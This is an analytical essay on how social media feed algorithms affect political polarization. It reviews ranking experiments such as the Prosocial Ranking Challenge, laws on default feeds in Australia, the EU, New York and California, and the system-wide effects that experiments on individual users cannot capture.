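| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that score well for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, but subtracts points for divisive rhetoric and toxicity |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defy party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration |
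| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to value |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to topics in the user's feed, up to 15% of the day's posts |

The first two rankers only reorder what the platform supplies. The second uses this formula:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

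Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, while toxicity includes insults and threats. Suppose a tenant tells a moving story about an eviction and ends by insulting the landlord. The post might score 0.5 for bridging, 0.4 for divisive rhetoric and 0.6 for toxicity, for a total of 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0. A polite question about bus times might score 0.3 for bridging and 0 for the other two. Uprank Bridging would put the tenant's story first, while the version with penalties would put the question first. On X, each of the two rankers moved posts by about 15 places in a batch of 50.

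The other three depend more on the researchers' choice of sources. Challenging Stereotypes alternated between liberal and conservative posts and excluded strongly partisan ones. Diverse Approval required a predicted rating of at least 3 out of 5 from both parties, but the team did not systematically validate the language model's ratings.

The next table gives each ranker's effects. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and a dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

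| Ranker | Affective polarization | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
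| All five, as published | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on average, on an index that combines the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, which is as much as it usually grows in two and a half years. News of the project featured the 1.5-degree change, but it is not significant at the 5% level (the interval runs from about −3.0 to 0.1).

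Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, points out in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that all five estimates are negative, which suggests that many kinds of algorithm might work. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five groups were compared with the same control group. If that group had become slightly more hostile by chance, every ranker would look helpful. The study also had ten primary outcomes, and the average effect on polarization would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing that many. The experiment is encouraging, but the evidence for any single ranker is weak.

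### Time and other outcomes in the Challenge

Participants spent an average of only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit on their computers, counting people who rarely used a platform. The published changes in time are small in minutes but amount to about 7% less on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. Stray says the team does not know why X differed. Total time across the three platforms fell by about 2%, which was not statistically significant.

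On every platform, the published time figures for all five rankers are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankers alone. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute. The statistical model is probably responsible. It compares people who are equally far into the experiment on a given day, and most of the control group is counted as starting with the two bridging rankers, a month before the others. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives 0.29 minutes less on Facebook, 0.12 less on Reddit and 0.13 more on X. The claim that reranking increased use of X therefore applies to some of the rankers but not to Diverse Approval.

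Users also reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether they had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen content they considered bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts people didn't follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that having one's preconceptions contradicted is unpleasant.

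Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or news knowledge. It is surprising that Add News did not measurably improve news knowledge, because it was designed to inform people and had one of the two largest effects on polarization.

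Six months of reranking had a smaller effect than a week of it had on X. The two thermometer results are not quite comparable, because Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between ratings of the two parties. The difference in exposure to reranked feeds probably matters more. Participants in the earlier experiment averaged 44 minutes a day on X and agreed to use it only in the browser. Those in the Challenge averaged less than nine minutes a day on all three platforms together, and the extension could not change what they saw on their phones.

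### Why chronological feeds did not have the same effect

Stray attributes the difference from the 2020 Meta experiments to the algorithms they tested. Differences in feed content probably explain much of it. On Facebook, chronological order made uncivil posts rarer but political and untrustworthy ones more common. Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts that had made up nearly 10% of the feed, and did not deliberately change anything else.

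Chronological order also removes relatively little hostility on X. In the feeds that Milli and colleagues collected, attacks on the other side were only about a sixth less common among political posts in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one, whereas the reranking removed about nine-tenths of the posts it targeted. If warmth changed in proportion to the hostility removed, switching to a chronological feed would change it by only about 0.4 degrees. This comparison is rough because the two studies define hostility differently, but the X experiment published in 2026 could not have detected an effect that small.

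Statistical power cannot explain why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect and the Meta experiment did not, because the Meta experiment was more precise. Even if the standard deviation were 35 degrees, their change of 2.1 degrees would be 0.06 standard deviations, twice Meta's margin of error. Power does matter for the Challenge, whose average effect of −0.027 lies inside Meta's interval of −0.03 to 0.03. The difference between those two estimates has a margin of error of about 0.04, so chance alone could account for it. The two studies therefore do not establish that the Challenge's rankers reduced polarization more than a chronological feed would have.

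The choice of platform is a less convincing explanation. Gauthier and colleagues switched people between feeds on X and found no change in affective polarization, so changing the feed on X does not always make users less hostile. Facebook users can also respond to a change in content. In an earlier experiment by Levy, cited by Stray and colleagues, those who subscribed to news outlets from the other political side became about one degree less polarized. Within the Challenge, the effect was only −0.015 and not significant among people who had not used X before it began, but it was −0.027, the same as for the full sample, when the researchers excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week.

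The date of each experiment could matter more, since Facebook was under emergency moderation in 2020 and X changed owners before the later experiments. In EurekAlert!, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that what was true of Twitter four years ago "might not be relevant to X today". A heated campaign cannot by itself explain the difference, because the Meta experiment also took place during a presidential election.

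Comparing several feeds on one platform at the same time avoids both problems. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* did this on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds. According to a summary of the study, it assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the last two showed people less contentious content than the engagement-based feed and gave them a positive experience. Chronological order may therefore have some of the same benefits as a targeted ranker on a platform like Bluesky. However, the study mainly examined whether users misjudge what other people consider normal, so it doesn't establish how each feed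 affects users' own hostility.

All of these experiments relied on volunteers, and only 3.7% of the people who started the Challenge's screening survey ended up in its sample. Volunteers may react to a new feed more or less strongly than other users would.

Piccardi and colleagues selected people likely to be affected by reranking. They admitted only partisans whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. If reranking had no effect on the people they excluded, the average effect across everyone screened would be about 1.6 degrees instead of 2.1. The content of the posts is still the best explanation for the result on X, especially since participants' feelings grew colder when the researchers added hostile posts.

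### Who decides what a feed should promote

Designing a ranker to reduce polarization means taking a position on how people should conduct politics. The Challenge's classifier defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical values. This covers both a bigot's rant and a nurse's furious account of a hospital that hid patients' deaths. Diverse Approval would replace an accurate and polite post about abortion if the language model predicted that only one party would value it. Add News drew half its posts from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and right, which favours the centre. Piccardi and colleagues' list of hostile features includes support for undemocratic candidates, although the parties disagreed in 2024 about who those were.

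Stray and colleagues accept that such choices raise "serious ethical and political questions". They say their goal is to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce agreement. This goal follows conflict-resolution practice and agonistic democratic theory, in which lasting disagreement is a normal part of democracy. They also used existing measures of polarization, empathy and support for violence instead of inventing their own standard of healthy politics.

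Piccardi and colleagues defend their goal on different grounds. They describe the eight features as threats to democracy that concern both parties, and found no significant difference between the effects on Democrats and Republicans. Similar effects on readers don't show that the reranking treats both parties' posts equally, because a ranker could demote twice as many conservative posts as liberal ones and still warm both groups' feelings toward the other party by two degrees.

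The disagreement is also about whether affective polarization is worth reducing. Stray and colleagues argue that polarization makes compromise harder and can lead to political violence, but acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence linking it to violence or support for undemocratic norms. Their experiment reduced polarization without detectably reducing support for violence. About half of the estimated change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, although neither half was statistically significant by itself. Someone who values party loyalty could reasonably regard that cooling as a loss.

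Platforms also chose the goal of maximizing engagement without asking users to agree to it. But this doesn't give researchers or companies the authority to choose a different goal. The participants in these experiments had consented to changes in their feeds, whereas a platform that made one of the rankers its default would apply it to everyone.

Users could instead choose their feed's goal themselves. Several members of the Challenge team are working on GreenEarth, a project that would let people on Bluesky and related apps pick or create such feeds, according to Prosocial Ranking Challenge. This answers much of the objection, but it would probably reach fewer of the most hostile people, since they may be the least likely to choose a calmer feed.

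### Feeds that users describe in words

A tool from Princeton called Bonsai lets each user write the goal. A user might ask for funny posts about dogs and news of Arsenal football club, with nothing distressing or political. According to Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?*, a language model then suggests accounts, hashtags and existing feeds to draw from, and the user can edit these suggestions. The user also ranks subjects by preference and decides whether recent, popular or relevant posts should come first. Users can ask in ordinary language for posts that are "funny" or "not depressing", which is hard to do with keywords.

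Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for an average of 12 days. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that the system helped them find relevant posts, avoid overload and feel more in control. Most enjoyed shaping their feeds but found that building one from scratch took considerable effort. Omar El Malki, the paper's first author, says that not everyone is ready to put in that effort. Some participants were interested in combining a Bonsai feed with an engagement-based one, so that they could state their main interests and leave the rest to the algorithm.

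The Bonsai trial had 15 volunteers and no control group, so it can show that people are able to use such a tool, but not how it affects their politics. A user could ask Bonsai for polite arguments from the other party, or for only attacks on it. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from users' stated preferences, those feeds contained fewer posts from the other side, so giving users more control will not necessarily expose them to more disagreement.

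Bonsai also works only on decentralized platforms such as Bluesky and Mastodon, which give outside developers access to their data. The researchers hope that X, YouTube and Meta will offer users similar control, but for now the companies decide whether to do so.

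## Laws that let users or regulators set the default feed

Some governments no longer leave the choice of feed entirely to the companies, but they define the alternative to an algorithmic feed differently. Australia plans to offer users a feed of accounts they follow, the European Union requires an option that does not profile the user, and New York and California limit the data a platform may use to pick posts for minors. European users must ask for the alternative, while in the two US states a parent must agree before a child can have the usual algorithmic feed.

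### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

On 8 September 2026, Australia's government published a draft law that would impose a "digital duty of care", making online services responsible for protecting users from serious harm. Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells announced in *My feed, My Way* that the law would also let people over 16 choose their default feed. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users, who could opt in to personalized recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow. Albanese called this a "genuine and enduring choice", quoted in Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out of algorithms* (2026). A platform that has a Following tab but returns users to recommendations on their next visit would therefore not comply.

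The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) let the minister require specified services to provide specified tools for managing features such as recommendations. Its section on these "user empowerment tools" did not mention followed accounts, notifications or the order of posts.

The draft's definition of a recommender feature would not separate the two feeds either. It covered any service that can select material using information associated with a user's account and display it to that user. A newest-first feed does this when it selects posts using the list of accounts a person follows. Read literally, the definition covered that feed as well as X's For You feed, so the minister's rules would have to state the difference.

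The opposition objected to leaving so much to the minister. The Liberal Party also warned of political control over lawful speech in *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*. A revised bill in October reduced the minister's powers, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026), and the Greens later agreed to support it in the Senate.

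Australia's Parliament passed the law on 25 November. It lets the minister decide which services must offer users a choice of default feed and how the controls work, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The government is still consulting on those rules, so the vote did not immediately change any feeds. The wider duty of care begins after a 12-month transition, in late 2027 at the earliest. The maximum penalty for breaching that duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

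GeekRadar also notes that the announced choice determines which accounts' posts appear, but not their order. A platform could rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement, as X began doing in its Following tab in late 2025. Users would then see no posts from strangers, but the platform could still put a friend's angriest post at the top. Unless the rules specify the order, two platforms could comply with quite different feeds.

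The Australian government has published little about the effects of letting users choose their feed. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) estimates the cost to Australian businesses at A$1.408 million a year, but the measures it lists do not include a choice of feed. The estimate covers costs such as legal advice and reporting, not lost advertising. If Australians who opted out reduced their use by a fifth, as Facebook users in the 2020 American experiment did, the platforms could lose far more than that in advertising revenue.

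### An option without profiling in Europe

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that is not based on profiling. EU privacy law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour. The requirement has applied to the first group of these platforms since August 2023. Platforms can keep the personalized feed as the default and require users to select the alternative.

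The article does not require chronological order or limit a feed to followed accounts. TikTok's European feed without personalization shows popular local and global videos, while its Following and Friends feeds are chronological, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. On Instagram and Facebook, Meta lets Europeans see Reels and Stories only from people they follow, newest first. Both approaches avoid profiling, but TikTok's popular videos come mostly from strangers.

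A feed without profiling can still reward engagement. If a platform ranked posts by total likes, everyone would see the same order, and the platform would not need to predict anything about the viewer. If it ranked them by replies instead, posts that provoke the most people would still do well. Article 38 therefore addresses the use of personal data but not the spread of anger.

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how hard it was to use a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram. Users could choose one, but the apps returned to the personalized feed when users reopened them or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025, a judge in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option directly and easily accessible to users in the Netherlands, and to preserve their choice. The judge gave Meta two weeks to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that,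 up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

The ruling left the personalized feed as the initial default, but users would have to opt out only once. If a setting keeps reverting, people count as users of the algorithmic feed whenever they forget to change it. Twitter's newest-first setting had the same problem in 2020.

### Feeds for minors in New York and California

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Senate Bill 976, both signed in 2024, prohibit platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The two laws define the term in nearly the same way, as a feed that recommends, selects or prioritizes users' posts based on information associated with the user or the user's device.

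Unlike the Australian draft, both laws make an exception for accounts a user has asked to see. A 15-year-old can follow a swimming club and get its posts, as long as the platform does not use other information about the teenager to order them. The platform can show the newest posts first, and apparently can also rank them by total likes, since that order is the same for every user. A feed of generally popular posts also falls outside the definition. The two states therefore restrict how platforms use data but let them choose among several kinds of non-personalized feed.

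New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state attorney general issues final rules. Her office published proposed rules in September 2025, including standards for checking users' ages. California's law at first covers only users a platform knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, platforms must also take reasonable steps to establish that other users are adults before giving them an addictive feed.

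NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, tried to block California's law on free-speech grounds. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely rejected its challenge to the feed restrictions. The court left individual companies free to bring their own cases, because whether a feed expresses a company's message depends on how its algorithm works.

| Measure | People covered | Alternative to the personalized feed | Who must act to get the alternative |
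|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, as announced | Users over 16 | Followed accounts, in an unspecified order | The user, after a notification |
| EU, Article 38 | Users of very large platforms | Any feed not based on profiling | The user |
| Dutch ruling | Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands | Any feed not based on profiling | The user, but only once |
| New York and California | Users under 18 | Requested accounts or generally popular posts, without personalized ranking | Nobody, since a parent must act to get the personalized feed |

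### Opt-in, opt-out and the power of defaults

In a YouGov survey in September 2026, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Yet three-quarters of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Part of this gap probably comes from people never changing the setting. But the survey covered Americans in general, not just regular X users, and some people who say they prefer chronological order might find it dull after a week.

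Even if the survey answers are exactly right, the default can determine which feed most people use. This would happen if only one in three people who prefer the other feed switched to it, and the 28% who named neither feed kept the default.

| Rule | Share of users with a chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic default, users can opt out | About 15% |
| Chronological default, users can opt in to the algorithm | About 91% |
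| Everyone must choose before continuing | Between 46% and 74% |

The preferences are the same in all three rows, so a high share of users on the default feed is weak evidence that people want it, whether the default is algorithmic or chronological. Requiring everyone to choose gives better information, although the result may still depend on how the platform words the question and which button it puts first.

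Australia's notification could work like the third row if people had to answer it, but the government's announcement does not specify which feed they get if they dismiss it. If they get the personalized feed, the scheme is closer to the first row. The Greens pushed for a stricter opt-in model in which people would get the algorithm only if they asked for it, according to exchange4media's *Australia unveils draft law to let users switch off social media algorithms*. Australian campaigners had proposed such a rule in 2025, with posts from followed accounts in chronological order as the default.

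An opt-in rule would affect many more people, including those who don't care which feed they get. If Facebook's 2020 results still held, a chronological default would show most of its users fewer insults but a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources. A regulator who chose that default would be accepting both changes for people who had expressed no preference.

### Mosseri's objection

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues that brands and publishers crowd out friends in a chronological feed. This is plausible because companies can pay staff to post all day. If someone follows 100 friends who each post once a week and 20 brands that each post three times a day, brands produce 420 of the 520 weekly posts, or about 81% of a chronological feed.

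The experiments support the part of this argument about publishers. On X in 2023, news outlets' share of the chronological feed was more than twice their share of the algorithmic one. Comments between friends also fell when Facebook switched off most of its ranking in 2018, although the resulting feed included many posts from Pages that users did not follow.

There is less evidence that an algorithm gives the space back to friends. On X, entertainment accounts and political activists took up much of the space that news outlets lost. Instagram's algorithm also recommends posts from strangers, which compete with friends' posts just as brands' posts do. The Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed in 2023 wanted the algorithm's posts only slightly more than the chronological ones, so frequent posters had not made the chronological feed much less appealing. The difference could be larger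 on Instagram, which is more of a network of friends. Instagram users did spend about 11% less time on the app when Meta gave them a chronological feed in 2020. Mosseri's explanation could account for that drop, but so could the loss of posts selected to keep them scrolling.

Even if Mosseri is right about crowding, a platform can reduce it without predicting engagement. In the example, showing at most one post per account per day would cut the brands' posts from 420 a week to 140, which would still be 58% of the feed. A separate feed for friends, which TikTok already offers in Europe, would exclude the brands entirely. Neither design requires profiling, and both seem compatible with the laws in New York and California. Mosseri's objection applies more to a plain newest-first feed of every followed account than to laws that leave the design open. This does not establish whether any of these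 designs would be neutral.

### Measuring the effects of the laws

If platforms sent Australia's notifications to randomly chosen users first, researchers could compare those users with others who had not yet received one, to measure how many switched and what happened to them afterwards. They could also randomly assign the fallback feed to measure the effect of the default.

Such an experiment would need to be large. If the notification led an extra 20% of users to choose the followed-accounts feed, and that feed changed an outcome by 0.1 standard deviations for those who switched, the average difference between the groups would be only 0.02 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take tens of thousands of people per group. Comparing people who opt out with those who don't would bring back the selection problem.

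The Australian draft did not require platforms to run experiments, but two of its provisions would help researchers. Rules made under the law could require platforms to share data with approved researchers at Australian universities. Those researchers could also use fake accounts ("sock puppets"), even where a platform's terms forbid them. Both provisions were still among those that the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined in November.

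A researcher could create pairs of sock puppet accounts that follow the same people, opt one of each pair out of recommendations, and record what both see. If the platform also offered the feed without recommendations in newest-first order, a third account could use that version. Comparing the three would separate the effect of adding strangers' posts from the effect of reordering posts from followed accounts, which most of the experiments on X could not do. Measuring political effects would still require surveys of real users.

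The draft might also have made it easier to trace changes to a feed during an experiment, like Meta's in 2020. It required companies to write a risk assessment before making any change to a service that could create new risks, keep the assessment for at least six years, and give it to the regulator on request. The regulator could order companies to publish information about these assessments. They would not provide a full history of an algorithm, since a company might judge that a change created no new risk, but researchers would at least know to ask about the changes that the company did record.

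In New York and California, a platform may give users a personalized feed without a parent's consent once they turn 18, so researchers could compare people just below that age with people just above it. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, except for other changes at 18, such as gaining the right to vote. For teenagers who have never had a personalized feed, this would be closer to a first exposure than the experiment on X was, because many participants in that experiment had probably used the algorithm before. But teenagers who lied about their age or had a parent's consent would already have the personalized feed, which would reduce the measured difference.

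## What experiments on individual users cannot detect

Australia's law could eventually change the feeds of many people in one country at once. The experiments so far changed the feeds of a small fraction of each platform's users, while almost everyone else, including the people who wrote the posts, carried on as before. They therefore cannot detect system-wide effects, which appear only when many users switch and posters and networks adapt. If everyone switched, posters might earn likes for different things, friends might pass on different posts, and different newspaper headlines might reach readers.

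Randomized experiments usually assume that one person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, which is called the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. This assumption rarely holds exactly on a social network, where one user's posts appear in another user's feed. Kalra argues that the Indian experiment came close to meeting it, because creators' incentives stayed the same and users' interactions didn't depend on a network within the platform. Those conditions make the estimate for individual users cleaner, but they also mean the experiment can't show what would happen if India banned personalized feeds.

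### How a large effect can measure as zero

Suppose ten newspapers compete for readers on a platform whose ranking gives more reach to provocative headlines. On a scale from 0 (calm) to 10 (provocative), the papers would write headlines at 2 if ranking didn't matter. One paper moves to 7 and gains readers, so the other nine do the same. The algorithm now has no calm headlines to rank lower, so the ranked and chronological feeds are equally provocative. Suppose also that each point on the scale widens the average gap on the feeling thermometer by 0.4 degrees.

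| Situation | Headline score in the feed | Average thermometer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of users switch: those on the chronological feed | 7 | 52.8 degrees |
| 1% of users switch: those on the algorithmic feed | 7 | 52.8 degrees |
| Everyone switches, and the papers return to calm headlines | 2 | 50.8 degrees |

An experiment on 1% of users would correctly find that switching one person's feed has no effect, even though switching everyone's would narrow the gap by two degrees. Real newspapers don't become identical, so a real experiment might find some difference between the feeds, but it would still miss the change in the headlines.

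### What posters learn from likes and shares

Clementson argued in November 2026 that research on misinformation has paid too little attention to this possibility. He describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" in which some messages get more reach, posters learn which ones, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. Ranking could then make misinformation more common even if switching one person's feed for three months did not change that person's opinions. His article is a commentary, so its argument depends on evidence from other studies.

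*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, supports the claim that posters respond to feedback. The researchers collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 people who had tweeted about either Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation or a passenger forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane. They trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognize moral outrage, such as anger at a perceived wrong combined with blame. When likes and shares for a person's outraged tweets doubled, they expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate adjusts for how much people tweeted and how much feedback their other tweets received.

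This effect can't keep growing at the same rate, because an extra 2.5% every day for a year would multiply outrage by about 8,000. People who had been tweeting for longer reacted less to recent feedback, which suggests much of the learning happens early. If so, established posters might be slow to change after a platform switched everyone's feed.

The Twitter data are observational, and a developing scandal could increase both outrage and the likes it receives. Brady and colleagues got similar results after accounting for events on particular days. In their two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, positive feedback also led to more outrage, but neither experiment varied the ranking. People like and share angry posts in chronological feeds too, so switching all users to those feeds would remove only the extra feedback the algorithm adds.

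### Posts passed on by friends

A user who switches to a chronological feed still sees posts shared by friends who use the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the user also still sees posts from accounts the algorithm led them to follow. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such influences probably biased the results of Meta's experiment with like-minded sources towards zero. Recommendations may have shaped whom participants followed, and demoting some posts for three months didn't undo that. The same paper suggests that the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues was less affected by this bias because it acted directly on hostile posts. This could help explain its larger effect, as could the amount of hostility it removed.

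*Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) describes the spread of content with a simple model. In each period, a user produces

content = baseline + effect of treatment + ν × content seen in the previous period

where ν is the amount of new content that each unit of content seen prompts from one user. Suppose everyone has the same number of friends and writes one hostile post a day. Each hostile post prompts 0.8 more among all the people who see it, so the other 0.2 posts a day come from the baseline. A chronological feed lowers that 0.20 to 0.18.

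If only a few people switch, they still see their friends' usual posts and write 0.18 + 0.8 = 0.98 hostile posts a day, 2% fewer than everyone else. If everyone switches, there are also fewer hostile posts to prompt replies, and the average falls to 0.18 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.90. This 10% drop is five times the effect found in the experiment. But the multiplier depends heavily on the invented figure of 0.8, and would be only two if each post prompted 0.5 more on average instead of 0.8.

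Some of Brady and colleagues' results are consistent with this kind of spread. People in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, although they may have joined those networks because they liked the tone. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's *Ranking for engagement* models another feedback loop, in which reactions make a post more visible and visibility brings more reactions. In the model, giving likes and reshares more weight increases misinformation. Moving one user to a chronological feed would leave that loop almost unchanged.

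### Headlines and campaigns

A newspaper writes one headline for all its Facebook readers, so an experiment on a small share of them gives editors no reason to change it. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, instead studied a platform-wide change. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had altered its algorithm to show less political content. Shen compared the online and print headlines of the same articles in major US newspapers for three weeks before and after the announcement.

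Average views of news posts fell by about 27%, while reactions per view and the number of posts barely changed. Online headlines on political stories moved closer to their print versions. Before the announcement, the gap between the two versions widened by 0.71 points for each additional point of political slant in the print headline. Afterwards, it widened by 0.41 points. Shen found no significant change around randomly chosen dates.

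The online headlines moved closer to print, but they did not necessarily become less partisan. In another of Shen's regressions, each additional point of slant in print was associated with 0.34 points more slant online before the announcement and 0.62 points more afterwards. Online headlines for stories with slanted print headlines therefore became more slanted relative to those for other stories. A better interpretation is that editors rewrote headlines less for Facebook once political stories reached fewer people there.

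The measure of slant is also crude, because it scores phrases by how often Democrats and Republicans use them in Congress. An online New York Times headline about a plan to "repeal the Affordable Care Act" scored as strongly liberal. The print headline used "dismantling" instead and scored as neutral, although many readers would find that word more loaded.

Shen also built a model of readers, outlets and the algorithm. In the model, changing the algorithm removes about 90% of the slant that outlets add online. This figure is less certain than the change in headlines because it depends on how the model represents the algorithm, whose rules Shen could only infer from how many views posts received.

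There is less evidence about political campaigns. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, leaked documents indicate that publishers and political parties were asking by early 2019 whether Facebook's new ranking rewarded negativity. Their questions don't establish that they changed what they posted in response.

### Modelling a switch for everyone

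No platform in these studies moved all its users to a chronological feed, so some researchers have simulated it. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, used retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. They call these accounts "leaders". After they removed less active accounts, each month's data covered roughly 7,400 to 9,400 users and 75 to 90 leaders. For each user and leader, the model predicts

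retweets = posts viewed × leader's share of those views × chance of retweeting a viewed post

Under the algorithm, a leader's share of views depends on how often the leader posts and how much similar users retweeted them the month before. For the chronological feed, the researchers let users see only leaders they had retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how often each one posts. If a user had retweeted only a newspaper that posts 90 times a month and a senator who posts 10 times, the newspaper would get 90% of that user's views.

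Switching everyone reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user per month, although retweets rose in about a third of the simulations. Users also spread their attention more evenly, by the equivalent of about one additional leader each. Segregation, measured by modularity, fell in every simulation. Modularity is high when leaders fall into groups whose audiences overlap little, and it dropped by 0.11. Even when only 10% of users switched, segregation fell in 86% of simulations.

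The model tracked real changes in segregation moderately well from month to month (a correlation of 0.61), but only under Twitter's existing algorithm. It also holds leaders' posts fixed, doesn't pass effects from one user to another or from month to month, and assumes that people view as many posts as before. The simulation therefore adds up individual responses without any of the adaptation that makes a full switch different. Part of the fall in segregation also follows from the model's design, because its algorithm steers people towards leaders whom similar users like and its chronological feed doesn't.

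Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform where the follower network could change. They used a language model to simulate 500 users, gave them personal details from an American election survey, and had them post about news stories, repost and follow one another. Each feed held five posts from followed accounts and five from strangers. The standard version favoured strangers' posts with many reposts, while the chronological version showed them newest first.

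The most-followed account averaged 56 followers in the chronological version, compared with 203 in the standard version. Users still mostly followed people from their own party. Politically extreme users gained a larger advantage in followers and reposts, perhaps because their posts stood out more among ordinary ones. That advantage was small in the standard version, where the correlation between extremity and followers was 0.11.

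| | Pisani and colleagues | Larooij and Törnberg |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Active Italian Twitter accounts | 500 language-model users |
| Strangers in the chronological feed | No | Yes, half the feed |
| Able to change | Which leaders' posts users see and retweet | Posts, reposts and follows |
| Held fixed | Leaders' posts and the number of posts viewed | The supply of news stories and the size of the feed |
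| Attention | More evenly spread by each user | Less concentrated on a few accounts |
| Political separation | Less segregated audiences | No change in following one's own party |

The two results on political separation don't contradict each other, because one concerns the audiences of politicians and news outlets and the other concerns follows between ordinary users. The feeds also differ, and a law that limited feeds to followed accounts would be closer to the Italian model.

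Simulated users may also behave unlike people. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that language-model users often drift towards consensus in discussions where real users would keep arguing. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) links the polarization in such simulations to how researchers write the users' personas. Larooij and Törnberg got similar results for the standard platform with two other language models, but that doesn't test whether real people would react to a chronological feed the same way.

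### The sceptical reply

Critics of ranking can easily assert system-wide effects that are hard to refute. If they cite an experiment as confirmation when it finds that ranking makes people more hostile, but say the harm is system-wide when it finds nothing, then no experiment on individual users could count against them.

The effects that these experiments miss could also count in favour of ranking. If every feed were newest-first, brands, campaigns and spammers would have good reason to post more often, and posts could get worse overall even if angry ones no longer got extra reach.

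Suppose hostility spread between people as posts do in the network model. An individual effect of 0.03 standard deviations, at the edge of Meta's interval, would have to be multiplied by about 37 to account for the growth of 1.1 standard deviations in American affective polarization over 40 years. Each unit of hostility would then have to create about another 0.97 units in other people, which seems implausibly high.

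This calculation doesn't put a limit on effects like the one in the newspaper example, where the individual effect was zero. But if such effects occur, posts should change after a platform changes its ranking for everyone, and researchers can check whether they do. Shen's study did this for headlines, and it could have found no change.

### Randomizing communities and posters

Researchers could measure some system-wide effects by switching the feeds of whole communities. If Facebook switched every user in 100 of 200 cities, most of a person's local friends would have the same kind of feed. This design is less precise than randomizing individuals, because people in the same city resemble each other. If researchers surveyed 1,000 people per city and 1% of the variation in attitudes was between cities, the 200,000 answers would give only as much precision as about 18,000 from an experiment that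 randomized individuals. The margin of error would be about 0.03 standard deviations, similar to that of Meta's experiment.

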